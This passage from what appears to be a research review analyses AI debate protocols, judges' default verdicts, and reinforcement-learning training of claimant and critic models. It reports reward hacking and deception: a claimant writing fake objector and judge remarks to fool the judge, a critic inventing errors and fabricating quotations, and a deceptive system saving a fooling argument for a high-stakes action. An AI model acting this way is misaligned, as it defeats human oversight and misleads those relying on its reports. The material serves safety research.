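This is the closest that Elasky and colleagues come to testing a rule about unanswered objections, but most of these debates contained no objection to answer. If every changed verdict came from a debate where Bob had objected, the verdict changed in 1 of 36 such debates for Gemini, about 7 of 25 for Claude and about 36 of 221 for Qwen. For Claude, replies may therefore have mattered in more than a quarter of the disputes.

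Alice also had no turn to reply, so her silence carried no information. A judge might reasonably react differently to a claimant who answers four objections and skips the fifth. To test that, an experimenter could delete replies at random from full debates, tell the judge that Alice could have answered, and compare the verdicts. Because these judges could inspect the program or grid themselves, the results also may not apply to disputes where the judge has to rely on the debaters.

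The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, did react to replies. When Elasky and colleagues included the later speeches, it changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. Wrong acceptances rose from 11.1% to 14.9% of verdicts and wrong rejections fell from 11.4% to 7.5%, so the total error rate barely changed. The judge seems to have counted unanswered objections against Alice and then given her credit for answering, whether or not her answer was good.

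### Changing the judge's instructions

Elasky and colleagues also reran the code judge with a simpler prompt, which comes close to testing the burden of proof itself. They removed the instruction to lean towards "correct", but they also removed the demand for a concrete failing input, a warning that Alice's defence might be biased, and an instruction to trace at least one example.

With the Qwen3.5-35B judge, the macro-F1 score rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancies and from 0.833 to 0.847 after debates, though the change for debates was small enough to be due to chance. Debate's lead therefore fell from 14.1 points to 7.3, which the study treats as the more reliable estimate. About half of the original lead came from a prompt that understated how well consultancy worked.

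They suggest that the sceptical passages had made the judge overrule correct programs. That can't be the whole explanation, because under the original prompt the judge wrongly rejected only 3.5% of the programs after consultancies, and eliminating all of those errors would have raised its score to about 0.73. The judge must also have accepted fewer wrong programs under the new prompt. Removing an instruction to accept when in doubt could easily have had this effect, but so could the other deletions.

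The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's score after debates from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because 13% of its verdicts no longer came in a format the software could read. To isolate the effect of the burden of persuasion, an experimenter would have to keep the transcripts fixed and change only the sentence about doubt in the prompt.

### Evidence that nobody has run

The rule that Bob must give a failing input assumes that somebody runs the program on it. These judges could only trace the code by hand, and a wrong trace can look as convincing as a right one. In one debate, Bob traced a correct program, left out a step that lowers a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. Alice pointed out the missing step, but Bob repeated the same trace.

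Bob objected to correct programs in 3.0% to 10.7% of the code debates, but to correct grids in at most 1.7% of the logic debates. Elasky and colleagues think this is because anyone can check a false claim about a puzzle's rule against several examples.

Judges also invented evidence. In another debate, Alice's program was correct and Bob agreed that it was, but the judge rejected it. The judge followed the form of the rule about concrete evidence by claiming that one line would overwrite the last entry in a list. The line above prevented this, so the claim was false. Elasky and colleagues found several such reversals and suspect that the instruction to look for counterexamples encouraged them.

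A strict demand for evidence can also suppress good objections. In one of the logic debates, Bob noticed that Alice's grid contained two copies of the input. He couldn't say which squares should be different, so he dropped the point and agreed with her. The judge returned to the point, found that every example contained only one copy, and rightly rejected the grid, which had 165 wrong squares. If the protocol had kept Bob's unsupported suspicion from the judge, as a burden of production would, Alice might have won.

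A correct program can fail a test if the test itself is faulty. Elasky and colleagues audited BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, and flagged problems in 646 of its 1,140 tasks. One test required a program to produce three files with identical names, which no ordinary folder can hold, so correct programs failed it. An objector who cites this test reports a real failure, but the judge still has to check whether the test matches what the task asked for, just as the judge of the median program has to check whether an empty list is valid input.

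In older experiments, judges had more dependable evidence. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) found no benefit from debate, and neither did a follow-up with a second turn. The later debates of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues did help judges, and they included verified quotations. In effect, the debaters had a burden of production that they could meet without asking the judge to trust them. Kenton and colleagues found less benefit where the judge could already see everything.

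### People who already have an opinion

Carro and colleagues collected one judgment from each of 507 human participants. The participants chose between two statements, so neither side had the burden of persuasion, but many people started with a belief that favoured one of the statements. For example, somebody who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research. Roughly half the participants in each condition started with a true belief about the general topic and half with a false one.

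The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate comes from only one of five conditions, and the percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. A group that starts below 50% on a choice between two options would tend to improve just by guessing again, so the final figure is better evidence than the gain. For a group of 92, that figure has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, so it isn't clearly better than chance. Still, the consultancy group did not improve, which suggests that the opponent mattered.

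A related condition tested people on a different claim about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time after the debate, up from 50.6% before it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and these ratings show what might happen if a protocol used confidence as its standard of proof. In the conditions that Carro and colleagues pooled for this analysis, 61.3% of all judgments after the debate were right. Among judgments with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were right, so confidence was somewhat informative. But participants were overconfident, and only 27.6% of judgments reached that level. If a protocol required a confidence of at least 85, the default outcome would settle nearly three quarters of its cases.

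AI judges knew much more about the topics at the start and gained less. The table gives their accuracy when Carro and colleagues didn't instruct them to hold any particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
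| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Gemma, a very small model, seems to have been unable to use their arguments, since it ended up near chance on questions it had mostly answered correctly before. The stronger judges were already right so often that debate had few errors to correct.

In other tests, the prompt gave the judge a true or false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then treated debates and consultancies quite differently:

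| Belief given to the judge | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |

A lone consultant, who argued for the true statement half the time, could talk the judge out of either belief. When both sides argued, the judge ended up with the belief it started with, held slightly more firmly. This would be expected if it found the arguments inconclusive and defaulted to its prior belief. However, the prompt told it both to answer from the assigned point of view and to give that view up for good reasons, so it may just have been following the first instruction. Some models did change their answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was assigned a false belief, its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate.

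### Order and length

The two debaters in these experiments spoke simultaneously in each round. Carro and colleagues chose this format because *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro et al., 2025) had found that sequential debate can favour the second speaker. They also showed judges each debate in both orders to cancel out any preference for the side read first.

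The second speaker in a sequential debate has an advantage because they have read the opponent's argument and can answer it. Swapping the order of the arguments on the page wouldn't remove this advantage. Most protocols with a claimant (Alice) and an objector (Bob) are sequential, since Bob can't criticise a solution he hasn't seen. A protocol that puts the burden of persuasion on Alice and also lets Bob speak last may therefore be stricter than its designers intended.

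*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how the order and length of answers affect AI judges when the content stays the same. On 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, while the best MiniMax model changed 11.7%. When the researchers padded answers with harmless filler, their measure of bias towards length was 0.547 for the small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

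More accurate judges were less sensitive to order, but order affected all of them. These tests used pairs of answers without debate, so the rates may differ for debate transcripts. Still, they suggest that when a judge has no good grounds for choosing between Bob's objection and Alice's reply, its verdict may depend on which it read second or which was longer. Swapping the order, as Kovařík and Carey suggest, and treating a changed verdict as undecided would reveal some of these cases.

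Yang and colleagues also found a default outcome hidden in their own software. They let two AI judges discuss a pair of answers, and weak judges' verdicts improved by up to 32 percentage points when their partner was strong. But the program recorded a vote for answer A if it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and kept the previous verdict if it couldn't read a later one. It didn't record how often this happened.

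The effect could be large. Suppose a judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time, answer A is right half the time, and the program can't read 40% of the first-round verdicts. The recorded accuracy is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If every verdict is readable in the last round, recorded accuracy rises by 12 points even if no verdict has changed. Yang and colleagues therefore don't claim that discussion caused the improvement, and they recommend that experimenters save every raw output and report the fallback rule.

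### Juries

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority verdict is right 78.4% of the time. But Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from the same model are far from independent. The correlation between errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. With a correlation of 0.7, the three judges' majority verdict would be right only 70.4% of the time, hardly better than one judge. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

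Correlated errors also weaken any rule that requires a large majority. Suppose a judge accepts a certain kind of false claim 40% of the time, and the protocol requires six votes out of eight. If the votes were independent, the claim would pass about 5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, it would pass about 34% of the time under the model that Yang and colleagues use. Most of the apparent strictness of this standard of proof comes from counting the same opinion several times.

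People's errors seem less alike. When Carro and colleagues combined several participants' answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%, the highest of any of their human protocols. Accuracy did not improve when participants talked to one another after the debate (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it).

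Discussion could reduce accuracy when all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In panels of three that had to reach a consensus, group accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority gave way 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority. Without the consensus requirement, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Requiring unanimity can therefore lead a judge who noticed a problem to drop the objection.

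Panels that mixed different models did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, and minority judges in these panels gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. Carro and colleagues had also given these judges different personas, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference in any of their AI panels.

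### Errors that a debater can look for

These experiments measure how often judges are wrong on average, but a debater who wants to win a false claim needs only the arguments that the judge gets wrong. Carro and colleagues report a theoretical result by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) that systematic errors in judgment can let dishonest debaters win, a risk called judge hacking. Voudouris and colleagues propose diverse juries as a remedy, but warn that adding more judges won't correct a bias they all share.

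Suppose Alice could defend a false claim with any of 20 arguments, each with an independent 5% chance of always fooling the judge. In an experiment that assigned her an argument at random, she would fool the judge 5% of the time. But there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 works, and if Alice can find out which, she can use it every time. Debaters in the study by Carro and colleagues had to defend fixed statements and never learned how the judge had voted, whereas debaters in training get that information thousands of times.

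## What debaters learn when the default is used as a reward

During training, a debater argues thousands of times, and the algorithm makes any behaviour that earned an above-average reward more likely. It treats a reward the same way whether the judge was convinced or was unsure and fell back on a default. Even a default that settles few points can therefore change how both debaters argue.

Suppose Bob objects and Alice has no turn to reply. If the judge believes unanswered objections, Bob gets the same reward for an invented flaw as for a real one, and he can invent one for any solution. If the judge ignores them, Bob's objections can't lower Alice's reward, so she learns to write whatever the judge finds convincing, whether or not it is true.

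Even a small reward can teach a debater to invent errors. Suppose Bob's reward is the share of eight votes that go against Alice, and the algorithm compares four responses he gave to the same correct solution. Three confirm the solution and receive nothing. The fourth invents an error, wins two of the eight votes, and receives 0.25. The judge rejected the objection by six votes to two, but it still received more than the honest responses, so Bob will invent errors more often. If Bob were rewarded only for winning a majority, all four responses would receive zero and he would learn nothing from them, but he would also learn nothing from a correct objection that won three votes.

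### Training with and without an objector

Kenton and colleagues used this vote-share reward in their 2026 study at Google DeepMind. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen during training. The problems resemble those of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The judge solves 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon overtakes it. The researchers know the right answers but use them only to measure progress.

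In earlier training experiments, including *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters defended assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, and half of those answers were wrong. Here Alice chooses her own answer, so training can improve her answers as well as her arguments.

The judge must decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, and the prompt gives no instruction about what to do when in doubt. The judge has to pick a winner in each vote, but an unsure judge will tend to split the eight votes, which works like a draw. The prompt does put one burden of production on Alice, since the judge must count her solution as incorrect if she relies on an advanced theorem without proving it.

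The study compares three kinds of reward for Alice:

| Source of Alice's reward | What the judge reads | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Debate | Alice's solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | No judge; software checks the answer | 77.3% |

Training on verified answers shows roughly how well Alice could do if her reward were always right. The judge alone leaves her 4.67 percentage points short of that, and debate recovers 2.11 of those points, which is the 45% of the performance gap that Kenton and colleagues report. The improvement is smaller when measured by errors, since Alice's error rate at the peak falls from 27.4% to 25.3%.

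They put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence. The figure also rests on three training runs with the judge alone and four with debate. The comparison with verified answers rests on only one run.

After Alice's accuracy peaked, it fell with the judge alone, even as her reward kept rising, but stayed near the peak with debate. This difference matters more than the peak itself because developers need an answer key to stop training at the best moment, and debate is meant for problems without one.

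### Measuring judge hacking in both directions

A rising reward can mean that Alice is solving more problems or that she has learned to fool the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues track the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let RA and RR be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and WA and WR the same for wrong solutions. The coefficient is

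(RA × WR − WA × RR) / √((RA + WA)(RA + RR)(WR + WA)(WR + RR)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one who guesses. The figures below come from an invented example with 70 right and 30 wrong solutions and one vote on each.

| Situation | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
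| Alice fools the judge | 68 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Bob fools the judge | 30 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Alice's solutions are equally good in all three rows. Her reward rises when she does the fooling and falls when Bob does it, but the coefficient falls in both cases.

In the experiment, the coefficient declined steadily when Alice had no opponent and held up much longer under debate. Without an opponent, Alice learned to bluff by writing the objector's part herself. In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, letter 8 has been typed, and Alice must find how many orders are possible for typing the remaining letters. She assumed that letter 9 would always come first in the afternoon and answered 128. She then added remarks by an imaginary Bob who couldn't find flaws and an imaginary judge who found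 the logic clean. The real judge accepted the answer. The correct count is 704, because letter 9 might already have been typed or might arrive at any point in the afternoon.

This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of Alice's solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge checked less and less, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

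When Bob was present, Alice didn't develop these tricks, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which the judge found convincing. He also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles rarely won a majority but sometimes won a few votes, which was enough reward for him to keep making them. He conceded often early in training but seldom by the end.

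### When a reply helped

In the main debates, Alice can't answer Bob's critique. Kenton and colleagues also tried giving her a rebuttal, but it brought no advantage with the standard judge. That judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step, so it could reject many bad objections without Alice's help. In one debate, Bob claimed that Alice's correct solution to a geometric sequence problem contradicted itself, but the judge redid the algebra and ruled for her.

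The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so it could no longer solve most problems for itself. Bob learned to bluff by making up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and he put his accusations in bold and capitals. This easily swayed the judge, as we should expect when a judge believes unanswered objections.

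The weak judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with a solution, critique and rebuttal, less accurate with only a solution and critique, and least accurate with a solution alone. Alice's own accuracy followed the same order. The weak judge with a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge produced without one.

The rebuttals were not especially honest or calm. Alice adopted the same bold type and capitals and accused Bob of misrepresenting her. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics than before, perhaps because it now had two conflicting accounts to compare. A designer who can't include a rebuttal in every debate could reserve rebuttals for debates whose judges can't check objections themselves.

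### The word limit

In the early runs without a word limit, Bob nearly always won by writing at length, so Alice could learn little. If the judge rejects every solution, right and wrong answers earn her the same reward.

Kenton and colleagues therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. A debater who goes over the limit loses reward in proportion to the excess. Peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

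A short word limit does little harm when an error is easy to state. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression, and she used a boundary value that the variables could never reach. Bob said that at this value her cubic equation had only one real root, when the problem needed three. The judge could check this and rejected her answer.

Other errors take longer to explain. The verdict depends only on the final answer, which can be right even if Alice's reasoning contains a mistake, so the judge may have to solve the whole problem to find out whether her answer is wrong. In 150 words, Bob can point out a bad step but may not have room to show how it affects the answer. If the judge then sides with Alice, Bob learns from the reward not to point out such errors.

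Some of the simpler fixes failed. In preliminary tests, debates that permitted draws did no better than training with the judge alone, and sometimes worse. These results give no support for using draws in this kind of training, though they don't refute the case for draws between two debaters who already argue well. The researchers also told Alice to present her solution in short numbered steps, without an opponent. Her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster than before, so breaking up an argument was not enough to protect the judge.

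### Two instructions, one reward

Kenton and colleagues gave Bob one of two prompts. The first calls him an "Honest Broker" and tells him to either report the one error that makes Alice's answer wrong or confirm that he found none. This gives him something like a burden of production, because a suspicion isn't enough. The prompt also makes his agreement useful to the judge.

The second prompt tells Bob to present the strongest evidence against Alice's solution. If he can't find an error, he is told to direct the judge to the part that most needs checking and not to suggest that Alice is right, since he may have missed one. This shifts more of the burden to Alice, because her solution then has to hold up when the judge checks it, even though nobody has alleged a specific mistake. In one debate, Bob only asked the judge to examine her calculation of a derivative, which was correct.

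The difference in Bob's behavior between the two prompts disappeared with training. His reward under both was the share of votes against Alice, and he learned the same adversarial, nitpicking style. He had no reason to confirm a correct solution when an objection might win a vote or two.

Rewards also overrode an instruction to deceive. The researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers, and at first she did, but she later ignored the prompt and solved the problems because right answers won more often. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training, since the judge still believed him and the reward did nothing to discourage it. Debaters will probably follow a written burden of proof only as long as they are rewarded for it.

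Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favoured, using known answers and a claimant that didn't change. Bob improved only slowly with this reward, though he learned quite well to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded him for his own assessment. They suspect that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to teach him much. Bob could recognise many errors that he couldn't get the judge to accept.

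### Why other experiments look worse for the objector

In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss, Alice again became more accurate at mathematics, but Bob learned to win with spurious objections. He harshly condemned solutions as incomplete or inadequate, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a version where he spoke twice, he would first agree that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in his last turn, when Alice could no longer respond.

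Alice was able to improve while the judge got worse because she only needs right answers to earn more than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a right answer earns her 0.4 more on average. If Bob's attacks lower these figures to 30% and 5%, it still earns her 0.25 more. The second judge would be useless to anyone who wanted a verdict on a particular solution, because it rejects most correct ones.

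The difficulty of the problems probably explains part of the difference. Wells and colleagues limited how long their model could reason because it could already solve nearly all of their problems before training. If Alice is right 95% of the time, an honest Bob can win only one debate in twenty, and nearly all the remaining reward comes from false objections. In the DeepMind experiment, roughly a third of Alice's early answers were wrong, which gave Bob plenty of real errors to practise on. That experiment also had word limits on critiques. The results look more alike when the judge is weakened, since the DeepMind critic then also learned to bluff.

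In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train debaters in prover-estimator debate, where Bob gives probabilities instead of objections. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still report misaligned incentives. So the problem can arise even when the critic doesn't write free-form attacks.

### Imitating training by selection

To test such protocols with fewer resources, Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitate training by generating many arguments and selecting the ones that do best with the judge (*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, 2026). For each question, a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model scores every exchange by estimating how likely the solution is to be correct.

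If Alice makes n random draws from N solutions and keeps the best, she ends up with the solution ranked i-th from the bottom with probability

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, compared with 2% for a single draw. The researchers select Bob's critiques the same way, but favour those that lower the score most. They can increase the pressure on either debater separately and measure the effect on Alice's accuracy.

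The experiments covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. When Alice had no opponent, selecting her most convincing programs raised the judge's approval but made the programs less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal further improved accuracy for programs and puzzles but reduced it for proofs. For proofs, extra time to think helped Alice more than any debate did.

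Selecting Bob's most damaging critiques had no clear benefit over his ordinary ones. If this held for real training, developers could give Alice a fixed critic and avoid training Bob to deceive. But Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and concluded that Bob must train alongside Alice.

Both findings could be correct. Selecting from 50 solutions to one question gives Alice little chance to discover a fixed critic's blind spots, and she can't carry what she learns over to the next question, as she can in training. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, Alice's skill at convincing the judge still transferred to new problems more easily than her mathematical skill did. Arcadia Alignment also cautions that its method may be too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

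The exceptions in the data show that objections help when they are substantiated. Stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming questions, where Bob could sometimes work out a numerical counterexample. On another question, he couldn't find one even at his best, and selecting his most persuasive critiques made Alice less accurate.

One program calculated the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weaker critique listed several small cases, each of which the program's formula seemed to match, then claimed that the formula must fail somewhere else. The judge still thought the program 59% likely to be correct. According to a stronger critique, the right answer for a centre with just two neighbours was 4, while the formula gives 6. This critique lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

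The right answer for this network is 5. The walker reaches one neighbour in a single step and then needs four more, on average, to reach the other. Bob was right that the formula fails, but his figure was wrong, and the judge accepted it anyway. If a judge doesn't check the numbers, selection will favour anything that looks like a counterexample.

### How much depends on the judge

Kenton and colleagues write that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the model being trained). Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks whether hacking depends on this gap in ability or only on the judge's own ability. The experiments pair two small claimants with eight judges, in 12 combinations, on primary-school word problems, with no objector.

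The judges accepted more and more answers, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any pairing. With one of the smaller judges, the smaller claimant's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept everything. The larger claimant gained 5.4 points when Wang rewarded it for right answers instead, so the judge's reward seems to have held it back. The smaller claimant showed no clear gain even when it was rewarded for right answers.

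Many of the accepted errors were simple. A fairly strong judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. An objector could have won this point in one line, because the judge would only have had to redo one addition.

To measure how deeply a judge has been fooled, Wang takes the wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start and asks what share of them it now accepts. If F₀ is the judge's initial rate of accepting wrong answers and F is its later rate, this share is

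(F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

A judge that goes from accepting 22% of wrong answers to accepting 54% has a score of 0.41. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

The evidence about the gap is weaker. In one comparison chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage over its claimant was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what the gap theory predicts. But 12 pairings are too few for Wang to formally separate the two explanations. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as their claimants, whereas debate is meant for weaker judges. The DeepMind experiment doesn't settle the question either, because weakening the judge both reduced its skill and widened the gap.

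### A reward can be wrong more often than an approval

A default that sometimes gives the wrong verdict can still be good enough for training. Suppose the judge's verdict is wrong at random with probability e. The average reward is then 1 − e for a right answer and e for a wrong one, a difference of 1 − 2e. If e is 0.2, the difference is 0.6, and Alice will learn to be right, though more slowly than with a perfect judge.

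Errors that Alice can predict are much worse than random ones. A trick that always fools the judge earns 1, while an honest right answer earns only 0.8. Random errors make the trick more attractive because they lower the reward for honesty. A default outcome that depends on something Alice controls, such as whether the judge is confused, can give her such a trick.

Even rare errors may do more damage than this calculation suggests. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) model debaters who never see the right answers and must learn from the verdicts alone what the judge will accept. For any number d above 1, they construct a problem that the best learner masters after d mistakes if every verdict is correct. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d × k. In standard learning problems, where the learner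 sees labels, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. A 1% error rate in the verdicts could therefore lead to a higher error rate in what Alice learns, though these are worst cases and real debates may produce fewer mistakes.

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute assumes that the system will make some errors. They use debate to argue that the system is mostly honest, so it must also be used for work where occasional errors are tolerable. Training has to continue while the system is in use, to keep it from becoming less honest. The approach could suit an AI agent that runs many small experiments, where colleagues can correct a bad result later, but not a decision that could cause irreversible harm by itself.

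For example, suppose that 10% of the actions Alice proposes are harmful, and that the judge approves 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the harmful ones. Using the judge's decisions as a reward gives her a strong reason to propose safe actions. Out of 1,000 proposals, the judge approves 810 safe actions and 10 harmful ones, so an approved action has a 98.8% chance of being safe. That may be high enough for routine changes to test code. But suppose the action would delete a company's only backup, and approving a harmful deletion is 999 times as bad as blocking a safe one. The chance that the deletion is safe would then have to be above 99.9% to justify approving it, so the company should block it.

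The 98.8% figure also assumes that Alice's harmful proposals are no more likely to fool the judge than they were when the error rate was measured. A deceptive system could behave well in thousands of small debates and save an argument that fools the judge for the one action that matters, so its good average would be weak evidence about that action. For such actions, the safer default is to block the action until every serious objection is resolved, even if the training reward splits the votes on the same points. Developers would have to keep these blocks out of Bob's reward, or he would learn to raise objections that nobody can resolve.
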